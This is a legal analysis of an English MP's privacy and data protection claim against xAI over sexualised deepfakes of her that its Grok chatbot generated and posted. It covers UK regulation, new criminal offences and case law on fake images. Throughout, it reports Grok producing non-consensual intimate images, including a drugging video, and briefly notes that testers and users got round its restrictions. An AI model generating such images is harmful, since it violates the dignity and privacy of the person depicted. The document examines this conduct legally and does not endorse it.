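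The Supreme Court made this route harder in *Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed* (2024). Kashif and Bushra Ahmed were directors of a company that sold clothes under a brand too similar to the Beverly Hills Polo Club trade mark. Under trade mark law, the company was liable whether or not it knew of the infringement. The court held that the directors were not liable, because a person who procures or assists another's wrong must know the essential facts that make it wrongful, even if the main wrongdoer can be liable without knowing them.

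To show that xAI was an accessory, Asato would probably have to prove that the company knew users were sexualising her picture without her consent. General knowledge that people were using Grok to undress women might not be enough. She said publicly on 12 January that she had not consented, and she and others reported the content, so xAI's knowledge becomes easier to prove from about then. But those reports went to X, not xAI, and came too late to give warning of images Grok had already posted.

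None of these decisions rules out the claim that Asato appears to be making. They limit the liability of people who help somebody else commit a wrong, but Asato is suing xAI over its own acts, from designing Grok to publishing the images. This is also why it matters so much to xAI to show that the users made the images. If the users alone committed the wrong, xAI would be at most an accessory, and the case law would favour it.

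### When a company's software does the act

xAI's most useful precedent may be one about search engines. In *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009), a training company sued Google for defamation because its search results showed extracts from hostile posts on a web forum. The High Court held that Google had not published the extracts in the legal sense. Its software had assembled them automatically in response to whatever users typed, and no person at Google had taken part.

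xAI could describe Grok in much the same way. But the extracts consisted of other people's words, which Google's software had found on the web. The fake images of Asato did not exist until xAI's system generated them, and Grok's account was the first to post them. Defamation also has its own rules about who counts as a publisher, and a judge need not import them into a privacy case.

*Getty Images v Stability AI*, which the High Court decided in November 2025, is closer on its facts. Stability AI had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on pictures that included some of Getty's, and early versions sometimes produced images with a version of Getty's watermarks. Stability argued that users were responsible for the output because they controlled it through their prompts. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held instead that the company that had trained the model was responsible, because it could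 have kept watermarked pictures out of the training data and users could not. She found that Stability had infringed Getty's trade marks, though only to a very limited extent.

This reasoning helps Asato most with the details that no user asked for. If her lawyers are right about the lifted clothing, it resembles the watermark, because it came from how the company had built its system rather than from a user's request. Stability's argument would be stronger for the bikini, since users asked for it.

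The judge was also deciding who "uses" a trade mark in the course of trade, which is a different question from who misuses private information. She did not rule on who makes an AI image for copyright purposes, because Getty had dropped that part of its case after Stability blocked the relevant prompts. The best-known part of her judgment is that Stable Diffusion is not itself an infringing copy, because it does not store Getty's pictures. That has no bearing on who is responsible for its output. Another High Court judge would take her reasoning seriously but would not be bound by it.

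A week later, on 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court decided a similar question about text. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine songs. OpenAI said that the users who had prompted the lyrics were responsible. The judges disagreed, reasoning that the users had typed only simple requests, while OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed the models and operated them, so its models had the decisive influence on the output. GEMA lost only its claim that attributing altered lyrics to the songwriters violated their personality rights.

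*GEMA v OpenAI* is a copyright decision by a lower court in another country, so it does not bind the High Court. Its facts also differ from Asato's, because a person who asks for a song's lyrics has no influence over the words, whereas the users who asked Grok for Asato in a bikini chose both the woman and the clothing. The Munich judges' reasoning about simple requests helps her more, since "Put her in a bikini" requires no skill or trickery. xAI would have a stronger case for blaming users if they had deceived Grok or worked around its safeguards.

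## Why is the case about privacy and data protection and not another law?

Privacy and data protection law allow Asato to sue xAI herself over images from January 2026, and to do so for distress rather than physical injury or damage to her reputation. Victims cannot enforce the Online Safety Act themselves, because that is Ofcom's role. The offences of creating an intimate deepfake and supplying a nudification tool came into force only after the images of her appeared. She could in theory have sued for defamation, harassment, negligence or a defective product, but she would have struggled to prove something that each claim requires.

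Audibert has publicly explained why the Online Safety Act was no use to her client. The legal team's reasons for leaving out the other civil claims have to be inferred, though most of the obstacles are easy to see.

### The Online Safety Act and Ofcom

The Online Safety Act 2023 seems well suited to this case. Platforms must assess the risk that users will come across illegal content, reduce that risk and remove such content swiftly once they know about it. Intimate image abuse is a "priority" offence under the Act, so platforms must take steps to keep it from appearing, not just wait for complaints. The law treats AI-generated content that users share on a platform like any other user content, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026).

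But a victim cannot sue a platform for breaking these rules. The Act "does not provide any private rights of redress", Audibert told Computer Weekly. Only Ofcom can enforce it, through measures that don't compensate the victim. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site, or to make advertisers and payment companies withdraw from it.

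Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January 2026, the day Asato posted that she had not consented to the images of her. The investigation covers X but not xAI. On 3 February Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act applies to search services, services that publish pornography and services on which users share content with each other, such as X. The Act does not cover a chatbot that only talks to one user at a time, does not search the web and cannot produce pornography. Ofcom therefore said it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service".

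Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, slightly overstates this by recording it as a decision that xAI was outside Ofcom's jurisdiction. Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate xAI's age checks for pornography. But the result for Asato is much the same, because xAI's choices in designing Grok are largely outside Ofcom's powers.

On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to make faster progress on illegal content, setting aside X's duties to protect children from pornography. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), its staff had found that accounts without a verified age could, in certain circumstances, still open pornography that X was supposed to keep behind an age check. This problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it as soon as Ofcom raised it. Ofcom made no findings on the duties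 it set aside, and said it might return to them if new information came to light.

The narrower investigation that Ofcom (2026) announced still covers the matters closest to Asato's case, including non-consensual intimate images of adults and X's duties on reports and complaints about illegal content. Asato says X repeatedly rejected such complaints about the images of her. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must first issue a provisional notice and let the company respond. After nine months it had not reached that stage, although it hoped to publish another update before the end of the year.

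Parliament has since tightened the rules. Platforms will have to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a report and stop people uploading them again, and AI chatbots are set to come under the rules on illegal content, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes. Future victims may well get images taken down faster, but they will still depend on Ofcom to enforce the rules.

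### The Information Commissioner's investigation

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regulates data protection in the UK. Unlike Ofcom, the ICO is investigating xAI as well as X (ICO, 2026). It opened both investigations on 3 February and named X.AI LLC, the company Asato later sued.

The ICO is asking whether the companies used people's personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they built adequate safeguards into Grok. These questions overlap heavily with the data protection half of Asato's claim. In *X marks the spot*, the law firm Macfarlanes calls the ICO's investigation "arguably the more straightforward regulatory path". That seems right, because the ICO can act without first deciding what kind of online service Grok is.

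The ICO can order a company to hand over information or change its practices, and can fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It cannot award compensation, so a victim who wants money has to go to court.

When it opened the investigations, the ICO said it had not reached a view on whether there was enough evidence of a breach. No decision had been reported by early December 2026, and Asato does not have to wait for one. A finding against xAI would not bind the High Court, but it could help Asato considerably, since the ICO can demand the technical details that her lawyers say they lack. xAI could cite a decision in its favour.

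### Making and sharing intimate deepfakes

Parliament has added the relevant crimes to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 in stages. Only the offence of sharing was in force when users began asking Grok for images of Asato.

| Section | Offence | In force from | Could it apply to the January images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66B | Sharing an intimate image without consent | January 2024 | Yes, if the image counts as intimate |
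| 66E | Creating an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent | 6 February 2026 | No |
| 66F | Requesting such a deepfake | 6 February 2026 | No |
| 66I | Making or supplying a tool for generating such images | 29 June 2026 | No |

Parliament had passed the creation offence in the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025, seven months before the images appeared, but the government had not yet brought that part of the Act into force. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* recalls that some critics accused ministers of delay. The Grok scandal finally prompted them to act. Criminal offences do not apply to acts committed before the offence took effect, so prosecutors cannot use section 66E, the creation offence, against anyone for the January images.

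Prosecutors could use the sharing offence, which covers altered pictures as well as real ones. The barrister Mariya Peykova (2026), in *Grok around and find out*, notes that the person who shares the image need not intend to cause distress. It is also no defence that the victim posted the original, fully clothed photograph herself. But the law does not treat an internet service as sharing an image just because somebody else uses the service to share it, and this exception protects X. xAI might try to rely on it too, although its position is weaker because Grok's own account posted the images. Prosecutors would also have to prove that xAI shared the images intentionally, which is difficult when software posts replies that nobody at the company looks at.

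Many of the pictures of Asato may not be intimate enough for any of these crimes. According to Helen Holder, a partner at the law firm KANGS, the newer offences only cover an image that appears to be a photograph or film of an adult and appears to show that person "in an intimate state". Broadly, this means nudity, near-nudity in underwear or something similar, or a sexual act. The definition excludes what people ordinarily see in public, so lawyers could argue about a plain bikini. The chloroform video has no nudity, so a court would have to decide whether preparations for a rape are themselves sexual. I expect most judges would say yes. The picture of Asato pregnant in a kitchen almost certainly falls outside the definition, however degrading she found it.

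A prosecution costs the victim nothing, and a court can order a convicted offender to pay her compensation, but the police have to find the offender first. The first conviction for the creation offence, in June 2026, depended heavily on luck. Computer Weekly reports that the man already had monitoring software on his phone because of an earlier conviction, which most Grok users do not. The software flagged other material he was viewing, and investigators then discovered that he had been uploading pictures of women and a child to an AI platform to put them in sexually explicit scenes.

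### Does the ban on nudification tools cover Grok?

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* targets suppliers instead of users. Since 29 June it has been a crime to build or modify a tool for generating fake intimate images of a person, or to provide or offer one to someone else. Programs and online services both count. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. If a company commits the offence, any director who consented to it or knowingly allowed it is also guilty.

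The section does not mention general-purpose systems, and the government has described the section's reach in different ways. Hanson and Levitt (2026), writing as ministers in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, told the House of Lords that the offence would capture "all intimate image generators", including AI models. The government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* refers to any tool that "can generate" such images, which would include almost every capable image model without good filters. The Act is narrower, because a court must ask whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the supplier made or supplied the thing for that use.

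An ordinary image generator that refuses to undress people would probably pass this test, even if a few users got round the refusals, while a dedicated nudification app would fail it. Grok is somewhere in between. xAI can point to Grok's many other uses, from answering questions to drawing cartoons. Prosecutors could point to "spicy mode", the permissive instructions and the enormous number of sexualised images in January, which a reasonable person might take into account.

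The Act also gives a defence to suppliers who prove they "took all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool on someone who has not consented. An app built solely to undress strangers could hardly use this defence, which suggests that Parliament expected the offence to cover some tools with legitimate uses as well. xAI could cite the restrictions it introduced in January, but it would have to explain why testers could still get round them.

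xAI's location would also make it less simple to prosecute than a British company. Slaughter and May described the offence as extra-territorial, and it does cover acts abroad by some defendants, namely British nationals and companies formed under UK law. But xAI is an American company, so prosecutors would need to show that it supplies Grok in England and Wales. They could argue that it does because people there can use the service.

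None of this could make xAI guilty for what it did in January. If a court decided that Grok was covered, it would be because xAI kept supplying it after 29 June.

### Using criminal law in a civil case

Asato's claim nevertheless refers to section 66E, according to JURIST. This looks odd because the section wasn't in force when the images appeared and she isn't prosecuting anyone.

English courts do not usually let people sue simply because somebody has committed a crime against them. In *Lonrho v Shell* (1981), the House of Lords confirmed that people can sue over a breach of a criminal statute only in limited circumstances, chiefly where Parliament meant to protect a particular group by giving its members that right. Lawyers could argue that victims of deepfakes are such a group, but nothing in the text of the new tool offence gives them a right to sue. Asato can use the offences to support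 her existing claims without winning that argument.

The criminal offences of creating and sharing such images may help Asato's data protection and privacy claims. A company that uses personal data must do so lawfully, and it is hard to call a use lawful if it involves a crime. For the January images, the relevant crime would be sharing, since creating them was still legal. In the privacy claim, the offences are evidence of what people in Britain can reasonably expect others not to do with their likeness. Parliament had already approved the creation offence in 2025, which helps Asato's privacy claim even though the offence was not yet in force.

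The offences help Asato most with the order she wants, which concerns images Grok might make in future. Anyone who deliberately creates or requests an intimate deepfake of her at that point will be committing a crime, so xAI can hardly say that it or its users have a legitimate interest in making one. It could still object that the order would cover manipulated images of every kind, including legal ones.

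A civil judge can also decide whether somebody committed an offence. The judge does not have to wait for a criminal trial and applies the lower civil standard of proof. If a criminal court convicted one of the users, Asato could rely on the conviction as evidence against xAI that the crime took place, but it would not prove that xAI had any part in the crime.

### Defamation and harassment

Peykova lists several other civil claims that a victim might bring against the individual who abused her image, including defamation, harassment, copyright and passing off. Peykova warns that such cases are complex and often too expensive for victims. Asato could have sued the X users who typed the requests, but she would first have had to identify them, probably by asking a court to make X reveal their details, and then sue them one at a time. Some might live abroad or have no money, and a judgment against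 any of them would not change how Grok works.

To sue for defamation, Asato would need to show that the images conveyed something untrue about her that caused serious harm to her reputation, or was likely to. This would be difficult because hardly anyone who saw the images would have believed she had posed for them. On X, Grok's reply appears under the user's request, so readers can see that someone has just asked a chatbot to put her in a bikini.

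The House of Lords considered very similar facts in *Charleston v News Group Newspapers* (1995). The *News of the World* had printed pictures that put the faces of two actors from the soap opera *Neighbours* on the bodies of people in pornographic poses. The article below explained that the makers of a computer game had created the images without the actors' knowledge. The actors lost because a reader of the whole article would have understood that they had not posed for the pictures. xAI's argument that its remaining images are "fictitious and implausible", which Claims Journal quotes from the defence, would be a much stronger defence to a defamation claim than to a privacy claim.

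Asato might have had a stronger defamation claim over a realistic image that somebody reposted without the original request, but she would have to show that xAI was responsible for the repost. Claimants also normally have only a year to sue for defamation, so time for a claim over the first images runs out in January 2027.

Harassment is probably the strongest of the claims she left out. The Protection from Harassment Act 1997 lets victims recover damages for anxiety and obtain an injunction without proving that anyone believed the images. They must show a "course of conduct", which for one victim means at least two incidents, and that the defendant knew or ought to have known it amounted to harassment.

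xAI could not escape just by blaming its software. In *Ferguson v British Gas* (2009), the company had sent a former customer a stream of bills and threatening letters for money she did not owe. British Gas argued, among other things, that a computer had generated them. The Court of Appeal let her case go ahead and was scathing about that excuse, since it is people who program computers and enter information into them.

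A harassment claim against xAI would be much harder than one against a user who repeatedly asked for pictures of Asato. Grok posted many images of her, which looks like a course of conduct, but she would have to persuade a judge that xAI itself was harassing her, or that it ought to have realised what its system was doing to her in particular. British Gas was pursuing Lisa Ferguson for money it claimed she owed, and she had complained to it repeatedly, whereas strangers chose Asato as the target and her complaints went to X.

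The other claims on Peykova's list fit even less well. Copyright in a photograph normally belongs to the photographer or their employer, not to the person in it, and a broadcaster probably owns the copyright in the interview on which the video was based. Passing off protects commercial goodwill. It can help a singer whose face appears on a T-shirt that fans think she has endorsed, but nobody thought Asato was endorsing Grok. English law gives people no general right to control the use of their image, which would have been the most natural basis for her complaint.

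### Negligence and defective products

Much of what Asato says about Grok sounds like a complaint about a dangerous product. Corbett reported in June that she wants to establish that companies are liable for the design of their AI systems, and claimants in the United States have sued xAI on a similar theory. In England, the two laws that most directly cover carelessness and defective products are both hard to apply to her kind of harm.

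To win in negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, broke it and so caused damage of a kind the law recognises. Distress alone is not enough, and she would normally need a physical injury, property damage or a diagnosable psychiatric illness. The published accounts of Asato's case do not mention a psychiatric injury. xAI would also argue that people do not generally have a duty to stop others from doing harm. Asato could answer that xAI created the danger itself, which is one of the exceptions.

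*Warren v DSG Retail* (2021) shows another difficulty with suing in negligence. A customer sued a large electronics retailer over the loss of his data after hackers broke into its systems. The High Court threw out his negligence claim, partly because it saw no need to create a duty of care where data protection law already set out the company's duties, and partly because he had suffered only distress. A claimant in a privacy case can recover damages for distress without being ill, so Computer Weekly's description of misuse of private information as "akin to negligence" is misleading.

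Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a producer is liable for damage caused by a defect in its product, and Asato would not have to prove carelessness. But the Act defines a product as goods or electricity, and Grok is an online service. A judge might interpret that definition to include some software, especially software built into a physical object. Even then, the damage must be death, personal injury or harm to private property, so she would face the same problem over distress.

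The European Union has rewritten its equivalent law. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI. It also covers medically recognised damage to psychological health, but not distress without a recognised condition. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is too late for the January images. The UK has also left the EU and does not have to follow it.

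### The price of using older laws

This leaves misuse of private information and data protection. Asato can bring both claims herself, directly against xAI, and recover compensation for distress if she wins. Both also applied in January 2026, and their wording is general enough to cover Grok without anyone having foreseen it. The offence that described the problem most precisely took effect less than four weeks too late to cover her case.

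The disadvantage is that these claims fit her complaint only partly. She objects that xAI built a system that let strangers sexualise her without her consent. In the privacy claim, the court will ask whether the images involved private information about her, which is an awkward question because the scenes never happened. In the data protection claim, it will ask whether xAI was responsible for the use of her personal data and had a lawful basis for it. Article 25 of the UK GDPR, Britain's general data protection law, comes closest to her objection because it requires companies to build data protection into the design of their systems. JURIST lists it among the provisions she relies on.

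So Asato could win without establishing much about what makes an image generator safe. A judge might hold xAI liable because Grok published a particular video, without saying which filters the company should have had. The *Warren* case adds to this risk. The customer also lost his privacy claim there, because the retailer had only failed to keep hackers out and had not misused his information itself. That gives Asato's lawyers a reason to focus more on what xAI did with her pictures than on the safeguards it left out, although those safeguards would matter most to other people.

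Slaughter and May thinks a ruling in her favour could lead courts to hold AI developers liable for other civil wrongs too. That is possible, but it would take further cases, each with a claimant willing to pay for it. Peykova wrote in January that the law left a "notable regulatory and liability gap" around the people who design and develop AI tools, and that the government was working to close it. The new offence closes part of the gap for prosecutors, but it does not give the person in the picture a right to sue.

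## Can an obviously fake image misuse someone's private information?

An obviously fake image probably can misuse someone's private information, at least when it is sexual, but no English court has decided the point. xAI argues that nobody learns anything private about Asato from a picture they know to be invented. That argument may well defeat her claim over the sillier images. It is much weaker against the chloroform video, because English judges have long regarded a picture as an intrusion in itself, whatever facts it reveals.

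### How the tort works

English law gives people no general right to sue for invasion of privacy. The House of Lords confirmed this in *Wainwright v Home Office* (2003), after prison officers in Leeds strip-searched a mother and son who were visiting a relative. The son recovered damages because an officer had touched him. The mother got nothing, although the European Court of Human Rights later held that the searches had breached the right of both to respect for their private lives. Asato compares what Grok did to being stripped in the street, so xAI's lawyers may well point out that the mother in *Wainwright* had no claim even after a real strip search.

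Misuse of private information is narrower. It grew out of breach of confidence, which protected secrets entrusted by one person to another. A talk from 5RB (2008), a barristers' chambers specialising in media law, traces the change to Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. Lord Nicholls, one of the House of Lords judges who decided *Campbell v MGN Limited* (2004), gave the tort (a civil wrong) its present name.

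The *Daily Mirror* reported that the model Naomi Campbell was going to Narcotics Anonymous and printed photographs of her outside a meeting, taken secretly from a parked car. Campbell had publicly denied taking drugs, so she accepted that the paper could reveal her addiction and that she was having treatment. She objected to the details of the treatment and to the pictures, and won by three votes to two. Lord Nicholls voted against her, but later courts adopted his test of whether the person had "a reasonable expectation of privacy" in the disclosed facts.

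That test is now the first of two stages, as the UK Supreme Court's summary of *Bloomberg v ZXC* explains. In that 2022 case, a businessman successfully sued the news agency Bloomberg for reporting details of a criminal investigation into him before he was charged. At the first stage, the claim fails if the claimant had no reasonable expectation of privacy. If she had one, the judge then decides whether the publisher's right to freedom of expression, under Article 10 of the Convention, outweighs it.

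For the first stage, judges use a list of factors from the Court of Appeal's decision in *Murray v Big Pictures* (2008), also known as *Murray v Express Newspapers*. A photographer had secretly taken a picture of J.K. Rowling's small son in Edinburgh. A High Court judge threw out the boy's claim without a trial, but the Court of Appeal revived it because he arguably had a reasonable expectation of privacy even in the street.

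| Factor from *Murray* | The Grok images of Asato |
|---|---|
| Who the claimant is | An adult and an MP, who has to accept more scrutiny than a private person |
| What she was doing | Nothing shown in the images really happened |
| Where she was | Nowhere, except that the video started as a real television interview |
| Nature and purpose of the intrusion | Humiliation, on her account; xAI could say mockery or political comment |
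| Lack of consent | She said publicly on 12 January that she had not consented |
| Effect on her | She compares it to a physical violation |
| How the publisher got the information, and why | Users pointed Grok at pictures of her, and xAI's system generated the rest |

The seven factors fit these images awkwardly because the judges wrote them with photographers in mind. Two of them concern an event, and these images don't record one. But the Supreme Court said in *ZXC* that the factors are not exhaustive, so a judge can give more weight to purpose, consent and effect, which mostly favour Asato.

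### What the two sides disagree about

xAI's lawyers say that "reasonable and sensible persons" would understand the images still online to be "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible", according to Claims Journal. From this they conclude that Asato has no reasonable expectation of privacy in them.

Of the three adjectives, only "implausible" distinguishes the quintuplets from a convincing picture of Asato on a beach, because every image Grok makes is AI-generated and every picture of something that never happened is fictitious. If xAI relies on all three together, its defence covers a fairly small group of absurd images. Reuters summarises the argument more broadly, as a claim that obviously fictitious AI content cannot breach anyone's privacy. On that version, a man could make a pornographic film of a colleague, caption it "made with AI" and leave her with no privacy claim. A judge is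 likely to be wary of a rule with that result, even though the man might still have committed a crime.

The defence also considers the images from the viewer's perspective, whereas the Supreme Court in *ZXC* took the claimant's. *Bloomberg v ZXC*, a post on the legal blog Panopticon, notes that the expectation of privacy must be that of a "reasonable person of ordinary sensibilities" who is in the claimant's position and faces the same publicity. What viewers believe still matters, since most people would be more upset by a fake that fooled their neighbours. But it doesn't settle the question, because a reasonable woman might strongly object to strangers sharing a sexual picture of her even if they all knew it was fake.

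Audibert, Asato's solicitor, expects the argument to depend on whether a deepfake is an image of the victim "in which she has an expectation of privacy". She told Computer Weekly that an image made to look exactly like someone, in order to degrade or harm them, misuses their private information.

That formula needs work before a judge could adopt it. A cruel cartoon can degrade someone without invading her privacy. Another difficulty is that the purpose was, at least at first, the users', and xAI will say it did not share it. Audibert's answer also does not identify the private information. Asato's face is not private, since it appears on her leaflets, and the scenes are not facts about her. Her lawyers therefore have to show either that the fakes do convey something about her, or that the tort protects people from more than the spread of facts.

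### False information can still be private

Under English law, information can be private even if it is false. The Court of Appeal decided this in *McKennitt v Ash* (2006), rejecting the obvious objection to Asato's claim. Niema Ash had written a book about her former friend Loreena McKennitt, a Canadian folk singer, and argued that McKennitt could not claim privacy in passages that McKennitt herself called untrue. The judges disagreed, saying in a passage Peykova quotes that what matters is "whether the information is private, not whether it is true or false".

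Peykova applies this to deepfakes. She thinks the image does not have to be real, as long as the victim has a reasonable expectation of privacy in it and somebody "used" it, for example by sharing it with the public. She adds that the position is "still not fully settled". Her paper is a short note for practitioners from January, before Asato sued, and it does not discuss whether viewers have to believe the image. There is little other English commentary on deepfakes and this tort.

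*McKennitt* helps Asato less than it first appears to, because readers of Ash's book had good reason to believe it. The barrister Hugh Tomlinson describes the rule as covering information that "purports to be private information about the claimant". His French example is Brigitte Bardot, who won damages in 1984 over a false story that she had attempted suicide. Unlike that story, a picture of an MP expecting five babies does not purport to be true.

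The reasoning behind the rule is also hard to extend to obviously fake images. The trial judge in *McKennitt*, Mr Justice Eady, pointed out that privacy would be worth little if a claimant had to go through a garbled story line by line, saying which parts were true, because she would reveal what she wanted to keep private. Asato doesn't have this problem, since nobody needs her to confirm that men did not drug her during a television interview.

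xAI can accept *McKennitt* and still argue that an obvious fake is neither true nor false information, because it makes no claim about anybody. A book that is plainly a novel hardly discloses anything about a real politician's health by giving her an imaginary illness.

One reply is that viewers can know a picture is fake and still learn something from it, or think they do. A realistic bikini picture is a guess at what Asato looks like with most of her clothes off, and viewers can take that guess seriously without mistaking the picture for a photograph. Much of the point of a nudification app is to satisfy curiosity about how someone looks undressed. This argument is reasonably strong for ordinary-looking pictures but weak for the ones that exaggerated her breasts, because those reflect what the user asked for more than how she looks.

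xAI might also say that Asato is really complaining about falsehood and should have sued for defamation. The Court of Appeal warned in *McKennitt* that it could be an abuse of the court's process to dress up a defamation claim as a privacy claim in order to avoid the stricter rules. But her complaint doesn't depend on anyone having believed the images. The *Neighbours* actors who lost their defamation case in 1995 had the same kind of grievance. Misuse of private information did not yet exist as a separate claim, so the House of Lords never had to consider whether an obvious fake could infringe it.

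### Why photographs are different

Asato's better argument is that the tort protects people from exposure as well as from disclosure. The main authority is the Court of Appeal's 2005 decision in *Douglas v Hello!*. Michael Douglas and Catherine Zeta-Jones had sold the exclusive rights to their wedding photographs to *OK!* magazine, but a photographer slipped in and the rival magazine *Hello!* printed his pictures. The court applied the same test of reasonable expectation as in *Campbell* (5RB, 2005), but it also explained that photographs deserve special treatment because they do more than describe a scene; they make the viewer a spectator of it, and sometimes a voyeur.

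The judges therefore distinguished intimate photographs from secrets printed in words. Once a newspaper has printed a secret, printing it again may do little further harm, because people already know it. But each new viewer of an intimate photograph intrudes on the subject's privacy again, they said, and so may someone who has seen it before. A repeat viewer learns nothing new, so if a second viewing can still invade privacy, it is harder for xAI to argue that a fake cannot do so because it reveals nothing.

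xAI has a decent answer. The wedding happened, and so did everything else in the photographs the judges had in mind, such as their example of a film star sunbathing naked by her own pool. The spectator was looking at the real woman. Somebody who looks at a Grok picture of Asato sees her face on a body that belongs to no one. A court would have to extend *Douglas* to cover that, and it could reasonably decide that Parliament should do it instead.

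Parliament's offence of sharing intimate images covers an altered picture if it looks like a photograph, so prosecutors do not have to show that anybody was fooled. This supports Asato's case that people can reasonably expect privacy even when an image is obviously fake.

*Campbell* also supports a wider view of what privacy is for. Lord Hoffmann, who dissented on the result but largely agreed with the majority on the principles, said that the law now protects autonomy and dignity, including a person's right to the esteem and respect of others. He added that widely publishing a photograph of someone in "a situation of humiliation or severe embarrassment" could infringe privacy even if it was taken in a public place. He had in mind *Peck v United Kingdom* (2003), in which a council's street camera filmed a man carrying a knife shortly after he tried to kill himself, and the council gave the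 footage to the media. The European Court of Human Rights held that the disclosure breached Article 8, although anyone walking past could have seen him.

That court has gone further on pictures in general. In *Reklos and Davourlis v Greece* (2009), a clinic's photographer had photographed a day-old baby without asking the parents. The judges called a person's image one of the chief attributes of their personality and said everyone should normally be able to control its use. They found a breach of Article 8 even though nobody had published the pictures. If English law protected people's images to that extent, Asato would hardly need to argue whether the fakes contain private facts.

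English judges must take these decisions into account, but they have been more cautious. In *Campbell*, Baroness Hale, who voted for the model, said that she could not have complained about a picture of herself going about her business in the street. The Supreme Court was stricter still in *JR38* (2015), about a 14-year-old boy whom police cameras had recorded during rioting in Northern Ireland. The police gave his picture to local newspapers so that readers could identify him. Three of the five judges held that Article 8 did not apply, because a rioter has no reasonable expectation of privacy in what he does in public. Control over one's image therefore strengthens a privacy claim in England, but the claimant still needs a reasonable expectation of privacy.

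Danielle Citron, an American law professor, argued in *Sexual Privacy* (2019) that sexual fakes are a privacy matter. She accepts that a deepfake sex video does not show the victim's own body, but thinks it wrongs her because other people take over her sexual identity and decide how the world will see her. This is probably the best account of what Asato objects to. But Citron was arguing about what the law should protect, and was not writing about the English tort, so a High Court judge would still have to fit her argument into the words "private information".

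### Three of the images

The assault video is Asato's strongest example. It is sexual and violent, and it is built from real footage of her rather than a rough likeness. A secret recording of an actual assault would be about as private as information can be, and victims already win such cases over real footage. Peykova cites *FGX v Gaunt* (2023), in which a woman successfully sued a man who had secretly recorded her naked and put the images on a pornographic website. Asato's case differs because the events in her video never took place, but on the reasoning in *Douglas* that may not be enough to protect xAI from liability.

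xAI says it removed the video because it broke the terms of use. That isn't an admission that the video was unlawful, since a company can forbid more than the law does. But the passage Reuters quotes from the defence, about images that reasonable people would see as implausible, concerns what xAI left up, so it does little to answer the claim over the video. To defeat that claim on privacy grounds, xAI would need the broader argument that no obvious fake can misuse private information. It could also rely on its separate argument that the users were responsible.

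It is much less clear whether the bikini picture misuses private information. People wear bikinis in front of strangers, so xAI can argue that even a genuine photograph of Asato in one might not be private. But Asato did not choose to appear in one, as someone on a public beach does. Grok's users decided for her who would see her and in what setting, and they did so under her own posts or pictures. A realistic, sexualised picture of this kind probably does misuse private information, particularly if it exaggerates her body for effect, but a bland one might not.

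The answer could depend on context, even for the same file. In the original thread, everybody can see that Grok made the picture, but people who see a later repost may have no idea. xAI's lawyers would want the judge to consider only the thread. Asato's lawyers can answer that people constantly copy pictures from X and that xAI must have expected it. This matters more for the bikini pictures than for the video, because only the pictures might be mistaken for real.

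xAI's case should be strongest on the image of Asato in a kitchen, pregnant with quintuplets. Pregnancy is normally very private, and *McKennitt* would clearly cover a false but believable report that an MP was pregnant. But nobody could believe this image. Judging by the published descriptions, it doesn't undress her, and it reveals nothing about her body or health. It is a sexist joke about where women belong. Asato objects to the lack of consent, and many people will agree with her. However, consent is only one of several factors in *Murray*, and its absence alone can't make a joke private information.

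Her lawyers could ask the judge to treat the images as a single campaign of abuse, so that the kitchen scene is judged partly in light of the others. A judge may accept that when assessing how distressing the images were. But courts normally decide what is private item by item, as the House of Lords did when it separated Campbell's addiction from the details of her therapy and the photographs. Asato could therefore quite possibly win on the video, and perhaps on some of the bikini pictures, but lose on the kitchen scene.

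### Is it satire of a politician?

If an image passes the first stage, xAI can still argue that free expression outweighs Asato's privacy. Published accounts of its defence do not mention satire, but it is an obvious argument because Asato is an MP who had publicly attacked Grok, and X users responded by mocking her.

Neither right starts with an advantage. *Privacy rights of public figures upheld*, by the law firm Swan Turton, quotes the usual instructions from the House of Lords case *Re S*. The judge closely examines how important each right is on the facts, considers the reasons for restricting each one and asks whether the restriction is proportionate. Swan Turton was writing about the then Prince of Wales, who had sued *The Mail on Sunday* for printing his private journal about the handover of Hong Kong. He won, although he was a very public figure and the journal touched on politics.

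Courts give some kinds of speech more weight than others. Lord Nicholls said in *Campbell* that the need to publish information about a model's drug addiction was "of a lower order" than the need to publish political information. Satire of politicians gets strong protection for the same reason, and the European Court of Human Rights has extended it to altered pictures. In *Schüssel v Austria* (2002), the court dismissed a complaint by the country's deputy leader about election stickers that merged his face with that of the far-right politician Jörg Haider.

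xAI's best case is another Austrian one, *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v Austria* (2007). An exhibition in Vienna had included a large painting by Otto Mühl that showed 34 public figures, all naked and many of them in sexual acts. Mühl had painted the bodies and stuck on faces cut from newspapers. One of the figures was Walter Meischberger, a member of parliament at the time, and he persuaded the Austrian courts to ban any further exhibition of the painting. The European Court held by four votes to three that the ban violated the artists' association's freedom of expression. Its reasons sound a lot like xAI's defence, because the majority stressed that the painting obviously did not try to represent reality.

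The similarity is limited, though. The faces in the painting had black bars over the eyes and the bodies were crude and exaggerated, so nobody could feel they were watching Meischberger, whereas Grok's pictures of Asato imitate photographs. The painting was also an artist's comment, however obscure, on a group of powerful people. Even on those facts, three of the seven judges would have upheld the ban.

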